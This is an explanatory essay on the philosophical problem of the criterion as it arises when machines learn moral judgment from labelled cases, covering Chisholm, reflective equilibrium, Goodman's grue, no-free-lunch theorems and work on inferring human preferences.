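# Learning machine moral judgment from particular cases without prior criteria

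## What is the problem of the criterion, and how does it arise for a machine?

People can teach a machine moral judgment by example. They describe particular acts, judge each one right, wrong or permissible, and train a program on the results until it produces similar judgments about new acts. They don't have to write down beforehand what makes an act right. But learning from cases runs into a puzzle much older than computers, which philosophers call the problem of the criterion. We seem to need a test of correctness to pick out the correct judgments for the machine to learn from, but we also seem to need some judgments that we already know to be correct in order to justify a test.

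The problem concerns how particular moral judgments relate to general ones. A verdict is a judgment that a particular act in a particular case is right, wrong or permissible. A stated principle is a general moral claim in words, such as "lying is wrong". A criterion must do more than a stated principle, because it is a general test that separates correct moral judgments from incorrect ones, or right acts from wrong ones.

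### The wheel

The problem comes from the Greek sceptics. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a handbook of the late second century CE, Sextus Empiricus recorded five "modes", or patterns of argument, that sceptics used against people who claimed to know things. Three of the modes cover the ways someone might respond when asked to prove a disputed claim, and then to prove the proof. They can go on giving proofs for ever, in which case the argument has no starting point. They can assume something without proof, but then, as Sextus pointed out, an opponent may assume the opposite with equal right. Or they can support the proof with the disputed claim itself, in which case neither can establish the other, and the sceptic suspends judgment about both.

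Sextus also attacked the idea of a criterion of truth, which rival schools believed they had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, the Epicureans accepted sense-impressions, preconceptions and feelings without further proof, and inferred less obvious truths from them. The Stoics relied on a class of clear and distinct impressions that supposedly guaranteed their own truth. Sextus replied that the mind has only its impressions and cannot compare them with the world, just as someone who has seen a picture of Socrates but never met him cannot tell whether the picture is a good likeness.

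Michel de Montaigne took up the argument in the sixteenth century. In his *Apology for Raymond Sebond* (HyperEssays' English text), he argues that we need an instrument to judge appearances, a demonstration to verify the instrument, and an instrument to verify the demonstration, so we are "round again upon the wheel".

### Chisholm's questions and three answers

Philosophers still discuss the problem mainly because of Roderick Chisholm, whose *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982) explained it with a pile of apples, an image that goes back to Descartes. Anyone can sort good apples from bad ones, because we recognise how good apples look, feel and taste. Beliefs are harder to sort because we need a method, and some methods are bad, so we have to choose among them. The natural way to choose is to see which method produces good beliefs, but to do that, we must already be able to tell a good belief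 from a bad one. Chisholm's sceptic asks why anyone who can already do that would want a method.

Chisholm framed the problem as two pairs of questions. Pair A is about what we know and how far our knowledge extends. Pair B is about how we are to decide whether we know something, and what the criteria of knowledge are. Answering either pair would help us answer the other, but it seems we can't answer either without first answering the other. Chisholm recognised three ways to respond.

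Methodists answer B first. They adopt a criterion and use it to decide particular cases. Chisholm's example is John Locke, who held that a belief is credible only if it stands in the right relation to sense experience. David Hume then proposed burning any book whose contents failed a similar test.

Epistemological particularism starts from an answer to A. Chisholm called it "particularism", but the longer name distinguishes it from a different doctrine in ethics. The epistemological particularist begins with particular things that we know, such as G. E. Moore's "this is a hand", and treats any theory that implies otherwise as mistaken. The particularist then derives criteria by generalising from the good cases. For example, Chisholm derived the criterion, which he credited to Augustine, that we should trust the senses unless something about the particular occasion gives us reason for suspicion.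 The starting cases need not all be equally firm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* describes the approach as assuming that we know more or less what we think we know after careful reflection, and then ranking beliefs by how reasonable they are.

Chisholm defines scepticism as the view that we can answer neither pair of questions, because answering each requires first answering the other. Sextus's position was more cautious. He classed people who assert that truth cannot be found with the Academic school, and reserved the name "Sceptic" for those who keep looking for it. He concluded only that the arguments for and against a criterion seemed equally plausible, without claiming that there is none.

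Chisholm preferred epistemological particularism but did not think anyone could prove it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* explains that each answer begs the question against the other two, because it starts from an assumption that defenders of the others reject.

### The moral version

The same difficulty arises wherever someone wants general tests and particular judgments to support each other. In *The Problem of the Criterion and Coherence Methods in Ethics*, DePaul (1988) stated the moral version, which replaces the questions about knowledge with the questions of which acts are right and by what criteria an act counts as right. A moral methodist might begin with the claim that right acts are those that produce the most happiness, and use it to judge particular acts. An epistemological particularist about morality might begin with the judgment that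 it was wrong to beat this prisoner for fun, and look for criteria that fit it. On DePaul's account, the two kinds of support also differ, because judgments about particular cases are deduced from a criterion, while particular cases support a criterion only by induction.

Chisholm's pair B conflates two requests that DePaul separates, one for a criterion of right action and one for a procedure for finding out which acts are right. A criterion is a property by which we can tell right acts from the rest. It supplies one procedure for finding right acts, since we can look for the acts that have the property, but there are others. For example, a person could adjust their verdicts and principles to each other until they reach reflective equilibrium, and then see what the adjusted beliefs imply about the act in question.

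DePaul insisted on this because, if any procedure counted as an answer to B, methodism would no longer differ from epistemological particularism. Epistemological particularists recommend a procedure too. They tell us to start from our verdicts on particular cases and, where none of them covers the case at hand, to generalise from them and apply the result. Engineers train a model on examples in much the same way. A trained model therefore gives its users a procedure for reaching verdicts, but it may not give them a criterion of right action that anyone could state.

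It may also rest on the wrong property. DePaul gives the example that all killings of Jews at Auschwitz in 1944 were wrong. This is true, but the place and the year are not what made the killings wrong. A model could do well for a long time by relying on similarly accidental markers, such as a turn of phrase that appears in most descriptions of wrong acts, and then make mistakes as soon as the descriptions change.

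Moral particularism, a doctrine in ethics, holds that moral judgment neither needs nor rests on true general principles. Chisholm's epistemological particularism is a view about where inquiry starts, and it leaves open what inquiry will find. A method can therefore be particularist in Chisholm's sense without assuming moral particularism. DePaul classes the method in John Rawls's 1951 paper "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" this way, because it admits only particular judgments as starting points. Yet Rawls was looking for principles that would "explicate" those judgments, a search that a moral particularist would consider mistaken. Similarly, someone can train a machine on cases alone and still expect, or hope, to find principles behind them.

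### Learning from labelled cases

In this kind of machine learning, each training case consists of a description of an act and a label, the verdict some person gave on that act. The model contains many adjustable numbers that determine its verdict on each description. During training, a program compares the model's verdict with the label and adjusts the numbers to reduce any mismatch. After many rounds, the model usually reproduces most of the labels.

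Developers want the model to generalise, which means assigning verdicts to cases outside the training set. Reproducing the training labels is not enough, since a list of the cases with their labels would do that. To test generalisation, developers keep some labelled cases out of training and then measure the model's held-out agreement, which is the share of these cases where its verdict matches the human label.

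As a toy example, suppose a description of an act consists only of the answers to three yes/no questions, which are whether the act deceives someone, whether it prevents serious harm, and whether it profits the speaker. Suppose also that a few people have judged four acts.

| Act | Deceives someone | Prevents serious harm | Profits the speaker | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A seller tells a buyer that a car with failing brakes is safe | yes | no | yes | wrong |
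| A student tells a friend, as a joke, that today's exam is off | yes | no | no | wrong |
| A seller lists a car's faults truthfully and still makes money on it | no | no | yes | permissible |
| A householder lies to a would-be murderer about the victim's hiding place | yes | yes | no | permissible |

Suppose also that the same people accept the principle that deceiving is always wrong. It fits their verdicts on the dishonest seller and the student, and it has no bearing on the honest seller, but it conflicts with their verdict on the householder. Immanuel Kant argued in 1797 that even the householder's lie would be wrong, and many readers have disagreed since.

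The principle is not yet a criterion, because it leaves truthful acts undecided. To make it one, someone would have to add that acts which deceive nobody are permissible. It would then cover all eight combinations that three yes/no questions allow, while the labels cover only four. DePaul thought that a moral theory should ideally be complete in this way, but that we certainly do not begin with complete moral beliefs. A training set is also incomplete.

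### Where the wheel returns

One generalisation that fits all four labels is that deceiving is wrong unless it prevents serious harm. Suppose a model has learned to give verdicts that fit this generalisation, and its developers test it on two labelled cases they held out. In the first, a passer-by truthfully warns a family that their house is on fire, and the label is "permissible". In the second, a servant lies to a poisoner, saves the intended victim and accepts a reward for it. The labeller dislikes the reward and labels the lie "wrong". The model's verdicts match the first label but not the second, so it scores one out of two. If a more lenient person had labelled the servant's lie "permissible", the same model would have scored two out of two.

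The score measures how well a model matches its labellers. When they disagree, someone must decide which labels are correct before we can tell whether the model or the labeller is wrong. Sextus raises a similar problem about measuring instruments in a passage from *Against the Logicians*, reprinted in the University of Athens' *The Pyrrhonians*. He remarks that it would be a pity to take great trouble over rulers and balances while neglecting the standard in ourselves that is supposed to test them. Held-out agreement is a good measure of how closely a model matches its labellers, but it likewise relies on a human standard, since the labellers' own judgments determine which answers count as correct.

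Developers can clean the labels by taking a majority vote, discarding cases on which the labellers disagree, deferring to a panel of experts, or throwing out every label that conflicts with a principle they accept. Each of these is a test for sorting good labels from bad, and to know whether the test is good, someone has to see whether it keeps the correct labels and drops the incorrect ones. This is the same problem as with Chisholm's pile of apples. It is less serious in many other uses of machine learning, where people can check a label without relying on the labeller's opinion. If a program sorts apples from photographs, for example, somebody can bite one. People have not agreed on a comparable check for the label "permissible".

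The problem remains even though the labels come from people who presumably know more about morality than the model does. Cardinal Mercier, whose treatise on certainty helped prompt Chisholm's interest in the problem, required an ultimate criterion to be "internal". He ruled out the word of an outside authority because the same doubts arise about the authority. By this standard, labels can't be the ultimate criterion, since they come from an outside authority. Like the person who has seen only the picture of Socrates, a model trained only on labels has nothing to check them against.

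Chisholm's three answers correspond to three ways of handling the householder case. A methodist who starts from the principle "deceiving is always wrong" will change the fourth label to "wrong" before training. An epistemological particularist will keep the label and give up or qualify the principle. A sceptic in Chisholm's sense will say that nobody is entitled to do either.

Sextus's ancient sceptic still had to live, and did so by following appearances, including local laws and customs, without claiming that these were correct. A developer could likewise train a model to predict what people would say about the householder, without claiming that they would be right. This avoids the problem of the criterion as long as everyone treats the output as a prediction about people. The problem returns when someone consults the model to find out whether the lie really is permissible.

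In the strict sense used by epistemologists, bootstrapping means concluding from a source's own outputs that the source is reliable. An example would be having a trained model judge a thousand acts and review its own verdicts, then concluding that it is reliable because it found them all correct. Bootstrapping is a blatant form of epistemic circularity, the flaw or apparent flaw of defending a source's reliability with premises that come from that source. People also use "bootstrapping" loosely for building up moral judgment from cases with very little to start from, which need not involve any such inference. Developers who train a model on the four acts in the table are not bootstrapping in the strict sense, because the labels came from people and not from the model.

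## Should moral inquiry begin with cases or with principles?

Most readers of Kant's example of the householder and the murderer find that they believe both that the lie is permissible and that deceiving is always wrong, which cannot both be true. Methodists advise keeping the principle, while epistemological particularists advise keeping the verdict about the case. Other philosophers suggest starting from verdicts and principles together and being ready to revise either.

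### Chisholm's argument for cases

Chisholm recognised only three answers to the problem of the criterion, so he argued for epistemological particularism largely by finding fault with the other two. His argument has four premises:

1. A methodist adopts a criterion before any particular case has given a reason to accept it.
2. A criterion applies to a vast range of cases, so it is arbitrary to begin with one.
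3. The empiricists' criterion leads to scepticism about things that we plainly know.
4. Scepticism has no more to recommend it than its rivals do, while in favour of starting from cases "we do know many things, after all".

The third premise concerns Hume, who by his own standard could be sure only of his sensations, not of trees, houses or other people. Chisholm sided with Hume's Scottish contemporary Thomas Reid, who compared such a philosopher to a traveller on a road that seems good until it ends in a coal pit, when it takes no great judgment to see that he has gone wrong. Chisholm also denied that we need to apply any test or criterion to know, for example, that this is a hand.

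Chisholm aimed the charge of scepticism at empiricism, so it need not count against a methodist in ethics. But critics of moral principles often argue in a similar way. If right acts are those that produce the most happiness, then a sheriff ought to frame an innocent man whenever that is the only way to prevent a deadly riot. Many people conclude that the principle is false. A determined methodist will conclude instead that the sheriff should frame the man. Anyone who replies that this is obviously mistaken has already assumed that judgments about cases come before principles.

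Robert Amico objected in 1988 that Chisholm had given no independent reason to reject methodism or scepticism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that "we do know many things" only restates what the particularist assumes. It argues that this is more than a failure to persuade opponents, because particularists must either leave their starting cases unsupported or support them with something else, which would then be their real starting point. Chisholm answered Amico that epistemological particularism at least lets us develop a reasonable account of knowledge, while its rivals allow no progress. He thought the problem had no solution, and he left open that someone might find a better form of methodism. His answer to Amico is weaker than it looks, because he judged an account of knowledge by whether it fitted the cases, and a methodist would not.

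The charge of arbitrariness is harder for a methodist to escape. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argues that methodists who don't claim at the outset to know that their method is correct have chosen it arbitrarily, while those who do are starting from a claim to know something, just as particularists do. He concludes that there is really only one non-sceptical position, and supports this by showing how easily a method can be restated as a claim, or a claim as a method. For example, Moore's claim to know that he has hands can be restated as a rule to reject any argument that he has none, and Locke's rule about sense experience can be restated as the claim that all knowledge comes from the senses.

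Even so, people can disagree about which beliefs to give up. Thomas Kelly, whose view Pickavance criticises, describes a spectrum. At one end, verdicts about particular cases always override general principles, and at the other, principles always override verdicts. Most people are somewhere in between. This practical disagreement remains whether or not we think of the starting points as different in kind.

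### Why some philosophers distrust verdicts

R. M. Hare, Richard Brandt and Peter Singer, all utilitarians, attacked Rawls in the 1970s for relying on ordinary moral judgments. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) summarises their case. Hare and Singer argued that prejudice, religious education and unexamined dogma shape our moral intuitions. Brandt added that how firmly someone believes a verdict is different from how much the verdict deserves belief, and that nobody had given a reason to think the two correspond in ethics. Without such a reason, a principle gains no support from fitting our verdicts.

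Making moral verdicts consistent does not remove the prejudice in them. Suppose everyone in a town judges that the baker, the miller and the headmaster may each pay women less than men for the same work. The principle that employers may pay women less fits all three verdicts and correctly predicts what the townspeople will say about the next employer, but it is only their prejudice in a general form. Brandt thought that Rawls's method amounted to "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". If he is right, we need principles that come from somewhere other than our verdicts to correct those verdicts.

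Hare started from the meaning of moral words. He held that people who call an act right must be willing to prescribe it for every similar case, including those where it would be done to them. The baker would have to accept lower pay for himself if he were a woman. Brandt asked which moral code people would support once they had used facts and logic to correct their desires, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Singer held that some basic moral principles are "rational intuitions", which we can see to be true by thinking about them.

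Defenders of verdicts reply that we accept principles, too, because they seem right. Beisbart and Brun make this point against Singer, whose rational intuitions are still intuitions. More generally, Carl Knight thinks that moral principles can't be derived from morally neutral facts, so they can only be justified by some kind of appeal to human judgment (*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, 2006). Hare and Brandt tried to start from non-moral material, but someone still has to judge that passing Hare's test, or winning the support of people with corrected desires, makes an act right.

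This reply shows that principles face the same doubt as verdicts, but not that either deserves trust. It is also compatible with distrusting some judgments more than others. The townspeople's verdicts on pay are suspect partly because half the townspeople profit from the arrangement, and a principle about fairness that they accepted while thinking about something else might be more reliable. To decide when such suspicions are justified, we have to compare verdicts, principles and facts about how people came to hold them.

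### Revising both at once

Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium is meant to allow that comparison. Nelson Goodman had earlier proposed a similar method for rules of inference, and Rawls named it and brought it into ethics. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he started from "considered judgments", which people make when they are informed, calm, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. In his later account, considered judgments include general convictions as well as verdicts on cases. We look for principles that fit and explain the judgments, and when the two conflict, we revise whichever seems less secure until they agree.

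Suppose someone considers the four labelled acts of the seller, the student, the honest seller and the householder, along with the principle that deceiving is always wrong. They are surer of their verdict on the householder than of the principle, so they add an exception for lies that prevent serious harm. Then they think of a doctor who tells a heart patient that an alarming test result was normal, because the shock of the truth might kill him. The new principle permits the doctor's lie, but it seems to them that the patient was entitled to the truth. They narrow the exception to lies told to people who would use the truth to harm someone, and now the principle fits every case they have considered.

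If they only match a principle to their initial judgments, they reach what Rawls called narrow reflective equilibrium. Knight explains in *Reflective Equilibrium* that the wide version also requires them to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories about people and society. One theory might be that lies are wrong because they take control of another person's decisions. It would explain why the doctor wrongs the patient, while the householder does not wrong the murderer, who has no right to help with a decision to kill. It might also change the verdict on the student, whose lie was perhaps permissible if the student admits the joke before the friend has decided anything.

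This reasoning could be circular. If the person accepted the theory about decisions only because it fits their verdicts on lying, the theory adds no support to a principle that already fits those verdicts. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, therefore required background theories to have some support of their own. The theory about decisions would have such support if, for instance, it also explained why threats are wrong.

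DePaul argued that Rawls's critics had misunderstood reflective equilibrium. They thought that a moral theory must be built either on particular judgments or on general principles, and that Rawls had chosen particular judgments. DePaul held that reflective equilibrium gives priority to neither, and so offers an answer that Chisholm had overlooked to the problem of the criterion. He did not claim to have proved this answer correct. In a note, he accepted Chisholm's point that anyone who tries to prove one of the answers will eventually beg the question against the others.

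### Can any starting point avoid begging the question?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this easier to test by separating two of the sceptic's assumptions. The first is that we cannot say which judgments are correct independently of saying how to tell, or say how to tell independently of saying which are correct. The second is that unless we can answer one of these questions independently of the other, we can answer neither. Anyone who simply assumes that either is false begs the question against the sceptic, but the sceptic also begs the question by assuming that both are true.

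Some philosophers have tried to improve on Chisholm by allowing the starting judgments to be revised. Paul Moser's explanatory particularism begins with considered judgments about particular matters, uses them to develop criteria, and keeps revising both until they form the best overall explanation. Moser argued in 1989 that this doesn't beg the question against sceptics, because any starting judgment might turn out to be mistaken. That is a fair reply to someone who doubts that we know about the external world, since the revisions could lead us to share that doubt. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a revisable answer is still an answer, so the reply is less effective against someone who denies that we can start at all.

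Ernest Sosa's version distinguishes two levels of knowledge. A person with reliable faculties has "animal knowledge" of many things without having thought about whether those faculties are reliable. They can use this knowledge to work out how they know what they know, and so gain "reflective knowledge". Sosa, too, starts from answers about particular cases, and his proposal works only if the faculties really are reliable. In ethics, someone with good moral judgment and someone with bad could both follow Sosa's steps, and each would end up with an explanation of why their own verdicts are trustworthy.

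Coherentists, who start from verdicts and criteria at once, differ over what they must assume. Andrew Cling's version agreed with the sceptic that neither the question of which judgments are correct nor the question of how to tell has an independent answer, but denied that this makes them unanswerable. That begs the question against methodists and epistemological particularists, who each think that one of the questions has an independent answer. DePaul's version takes no position on independence, but it begins with beliefs about both questions and so assumes that we already have some answers. Cling eventually adopted a sceptical position, and by 2009 DePaul had accepted that every response begs the question.

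DePaul's version may not be neutral even between methodism and epistemological particularism. Singer complained that wide reflective equilibrium is "close to vacuous" because it can absorb any criticism as one more consideration. T. M. Scanlon had already considered the charge of emptiness in 2003. In a passage that Knight quotes, he argued that the method does exclude something, because it forbids us to single out any class of judgments in advance as justified on some other basis. That is a good answer to the charge, but strict methodists, who single out principles, and strict epistemological particularists, who single out verdicts, would both reject the rule.

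Earl Conee tried to assume less by starting from how things seem to us, without yet believing any of it. For example, it may seem both that the householder is allowed to lie and that deceiving is always wrong. We then drop some of these impressions and give others more weight until we reach equilibrium. His method doesn't rule out scepticism from the start, because we might end up suspending judgment about everything. Of the responses described here, it begs the fewest questions.

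Conee's approach depends on reflective equilibrium, and critics may say that this is itself a criterion, which would make him a methodist. Kevin McCain and William Rowley replied in 2014 that people can follow a method without having any beliefs about it, just as a slow driver can obey a speed limit without knowing it exists. Conee therefore doesn't need the premise that the method is good. This reply works for someone who already reasons this way, but it is less helpful to someone choosing among methods. A developer deciding how to settle conflicts between labels and principles, for example, wants to know why this method is better than the others. Using the method to conclude that it is reliable would be circular, and epistemologists disagree about whether that kind of circularity is harmful.

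### Several equilibria, and coherent mistakes

Even if we set the sceptic aside, two careful people can use the method and reach different equilibria, and so can one person who starts from different judgments or considers them in a different order. In the householder case, Kant kept the principle and gave up the verdict, while most of his critics did the reverse, and either choice removes the conflict. Rawls acknowledged that there might be several equilibria but did not pursue the question.

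Scanlon responded that reaching equilibrium doesn't guarantee that a person's principles are justified. When two people disagree, they can go back through their reasoning, find where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. If they find no fault on either side, Knight suggests that we may have to accept that both views are equally justified. That is itself an objective judgment about the views, but it doesn't tell the householder what to do.

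Irrelevant influences can also affect the moral views people reach. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral cases swayed the judgments of professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Knight replies that people in wide equilibrium can learn about such biases from psychology and compensate for them. Because reflection alone did not help these philosophers, compensating would probably take deliberate measures, such as judging the same cases again in a different order.

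Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a more serious objection in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). A person could be calm, well informed and confident, stand to gain nothing, and still sincerely judge that killing people at random is morally required. That judgment would meet Rawls's conditions. If the person then brought the rest of their beliefs into line with it, they would reach an equilibrium that was coherent but horribly wrong. One remedy is to admit only judgments that are already justified. Knight objects that we would then need moral and epistemic standards for choosing them before the inquiry began. This makes the remedy circular, because the inquiry was supposed to supply those standards.

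Beisbart and Brun answer partly that we should expect less, since a justified belief can be false and no method can turn arbitrary beliefs into sensible ones. They also stress that background theories can correct widespread errors. For example, many people believe that a roulette wheel is due to land on black after a run of reds, and probability theory gives them a reason to drop that belief. The example is less encouraging for ethics, which has no theory of comparable authority.

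Beisbart and Brun's other answer goes back to Brandt. They concede that coherence can only increase the credibility that some judgments already have independently, so if the random killer's judgments have none, making them coherent will not justify them. This handles the example, but it raises the question of whether our own judgments are any better. Beisbart and Brun find it plausible that a normal person's sense of what is credible is reasonably accurate, and they say that anyone who isn't a sceptic about justification has to presuppose this. Brandt's complaint was that, in ethics, nobody had given a reason to believe it. Defenders of reflective equilibrium find the assumption reasonable, but they have no argument that should persuade someone who doubts it. Tersman (2018) nevertheless called reflective equilibrium the most popular approach to questions of method in ethics, and argued that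 nothing in the recent debate decisively refutes it.

### Doing without a proof

Amico thought that we should stop looking for a solution to the problem of the criterion. On his account, a question is a problem for us only while we are in rational doubt about its answer, and we can lose that doubt by seeing that no adequate answer is possible. For example, someone who understands why a circle can't be square stops wondering how to make a square one. Amico held that the problem of the criterion dissolves in the same way once we see that no answer to it could be justified to the sceptic.

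Sharon Ryan objected in 1996 that this sounds like agreeing with the sceptic. Amico replied that the sceptics haven't won either, because they can't justify their position to methodists or epistemological particularists. Cling's objection is harder to answer. He argued that the problem arises from commitments of our own that are each plausible but can't all be true, so it would remain even if there were no sceptic to convince.

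A pragmatist can accept that every starting point takes something on trust, and choose one for what it helps us do. The Alignment Forum's page on the problem of the criterion interprets the problem as showing that we can't ground knowledge in more knowledge, and lists self-consistency, ungrounded assumptions and purpose as common alternatives. Purpose is a reasonable guide when we can tell whether we have achieved it. For example, a company that wants to predict which posts its users will find offensive can compare its predictions with complaints. But someone who wants to find out which acts are right can't check their success this way, because they would already need to know which acts are right.

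Whether the problem of the criterion is still open depends partly on whether a proof that it can't be solved would close it. In computer science, such a proof does close a problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and nobody now searches for one. But Turing had first defined exactly what he meant by a procedure. The problem of the criterion has no agreed mathematical statement from which to derive a similar result. Amico's argument that it is impossible to solve relies instead on the failure of earlier answers and on an informal account of what the sceptic demands. Philosophers who think Conee's answer succeeds, for example, have no reason yet to accept Amico's argument.

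## Can a learner begin from verdicts with no criterion at all?

Developers can collect verdicts on cases and train a program to generalise from them without first proving that moral inquiry should start from cases. But any finite set of verdicts fits many generalisations, and these imply different verdicts on cases that nobody has judged yet.

### Sixteen ways to fill four gaps

The earlier example of four labelled acts is small enough to count the possibilities. Its three yes/no questions, about deceiving someone, preventing serious harm and profiting the speaker, distinguish 2³ = 8 types of act. The labels cover four types and leave four open. Each open type could be wrong or permissible, which means that 2⁴ = 16 complete classifications fit the labels perfectly. Three of them correspond to these rules:

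- **Harm exception:** an act is wrong if it deceives someone, unless it prevents serious harm.
- **Unpaid exception:** an act is wrong if it deceives someone, unless it prevents serious harm and earns the speaker nothing.
- **Mismatch:** an act is wrong if the answers to the first two questions differ.

| Act of an open type | Harm exception | Unpaid exception | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passer-by truthfully warns a family of a fire | permissible | permissible | wrong |
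| A servant lies to a poisoner, saves the victim and accepts a reward | permissible | wrong | permissible |
| A surveyor, for a fee, truthfully warns that a roof is about to fall | permissible | permissible | wrong |
| A stranger tells a tourist the right time | permissible | permissible | permissible |

The mismatch rule is absurd, but it fits all four labels and is no longer than the other rules. We reject it because of an opinion we already have about fire warnings, which isn't in the labels.

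More labels would help, and if people judged an act of every type, only one classification would remain. But the three questions may not be enough. The doctor who hides an alarming test result from a heart patient gets the same three answers as the householder, yet someone might judge that the doctor acted wrongly and the householder did not. To separate them, we would need a fourth question, such as whether the listener would use the truth to hurt someone. Each added question doubles the number of types, so thirty questions would distinguish more than a billion.

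Nelson Goodman made the general point in the 1950s with an invented colour. An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

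Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words we start with. Our definition of "grue" mentions a date, but people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Similarly, the mismatch rule would be the easiest of the three rules to state if we had a word for acts whose first two answers match.

Goodman's own solution was to prefer the terms that people have long used in successful predictions. This works less well in ethics. In the town where everyone thinks that employers may pay women less, "woman" has long predicted people's verdicts about pay.

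A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, something that makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. For example, a developer might allow only rules that use the first two questions. Only two rules, the harm exception and the mismatch rule, would then fit the four labels, and a label on the fire warning would decide between them. But the model could never learn that it matters whether a liar gets paid.

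### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved what are now called no-free-lunch theorems, which seem to make every inductive bias equally good. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes/no features, but the same reasoning applies to the four open types of act. Whatever verdicts a model gives on them, one of the 16 possible classifications agrees with all four verdicts, four agree with three, six with two, four with one, and one with none. If all 16 are equally likely, every model gets two out of four right on average, which is no better than tossing a coin.

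Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, which would make choosing the rule that does best on held-out cases no more sensible than choosing the one that does worst. But treating all 16 classifications as equally likely amounts to assuming that known labels are no evidence about unknown ones, so that the verdict on the householder's lie, for instance, would not help us predict the verdict on the servant's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this assumes from the start that learning is impossible. Wolpert thought that anyone who uses a learning algorithm must show that the assumption is false. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify it, and that he never did.

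A weaker version of the theorem still holds without it. For any method that takes only data and returns a generalisation, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. In our example, reversing the model's four verdicts on the open types gives another of the 16 classifications, which also fits every label. If that classification is the correct one, the model is wrong about all four types, and a method that always picked it would get them all right. So no inductive bias works everywhere, although some may work much better than others in the world we live in.

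Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods were never meant to work from data alone. The user also supplies a class of candidate rules, and the method looks for a good one among them. Such a method can have a guarantee relative to that class. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg describes the best-known guarantee, which is for the method of choosing whichever rule makes the fewest mistakes on the training cases. If the class is not too rich and all the cases come independently from the same source, then with enough training cases the chosen rule will very probably do almost as well on new cases as the best rule in the class. This is a good reason to trust the method, but not the class. If the class leaves out every rule that mentions payment, the guarantee still holds, but the model can't match a labeller who objects to the servant's reward.

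### Separating values from mistakes

A verdict depends partly on the labeller's moral view and partly on factors such as tiredness, haste and prejudice. The person who called the servant's lie "wrong" may believe that nobody should be paid for lying, or may have been briefly annoyed by the reward. We want the model to learn the moral view without the mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied a similar problem, which is how a machine could work out what people want from what they do. They describe a person as a pair. The reward function gives each action in each situation a score for how much the person values it, and the "planner" turns those scores into behaviour, complete with the person's biases and errors. Even if a machine knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, many pairs would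 fit. Here are three that always do:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the same behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, and the planner chooses it perfectly.
- The person wants to do anything except what they do, and the planner always picks the action they value least.

Any sensible pair of values and planner also has a mirror image, with the opposite values and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever values it is given. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate how opposite values can lead to the same choice. Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and believe, based on the cards, that he probably has a worse hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has a better one.

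When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a policy known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the behaviour is enough to reproduce it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each of the three odd pairs adds only a few lines to that program, so all three are about as simple as a pair that fits the behaviour can be. The mirror image of a sensible pair is about as simple as the original, because it only adds two minus signs.

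The sensible pair is probably more complicated, since it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to account for such differences. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is more complicated. Their proofs also require a reasonable programming language, because someone could always invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. They conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which it can't get from observation alone. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

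Much of this carries over to verdicts. Suppose a labeller has judged all eight types of act in our example. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible moral views about them, and each fits the labels under some assumption about which labels are mistaken. For example, the labeller may be right about every type, wrong only about the servant, or wrong about all eight.

The analogy is looser in other ways. Verdicts are statements, and we normally assume that people who say "wrong" mean it, so it is hard to believe that a labeller is wrong about everything. This is still an assumption about the labeller, but we need it to understand anybody at all. Predicting labels also doesn't require separating the labeller's views from their mistakes. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post about the result, observes that two physical theories with identical predictions are equally useful for prediction.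 The distinction between views and mistakes matters when a machine acts on the values it has inferred, or when someone asks it which labels were mistakes. Even if we learned a labeller's moral view exactly, the view could be false, a possibility that doesn't arise when we are only trying to find out what someone wants.

Later work has looked for assumptions that would be enough. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) considers the case where we already know what a person was trying to achieve on some tasks. A program can use those tasks to learn the person's typical errors, then correct for those errors on other tasks. A known bias can even be informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a setting where a rational person would avoid a hole wherever the larger reward lay, but an optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, and so reveals where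 that reward is.

Even a learner that knows how people decide can't always infer their preferences from their actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that under most models of behaviour, several reward functions fit the same actions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) finds that this ambiguity is serious for anyone whose preference between a small early reward and a larger later one can change as both get closer, which seems to be true of most people. Their behaviour doesn't reveal enough about their preferences to determine what would be best for them.

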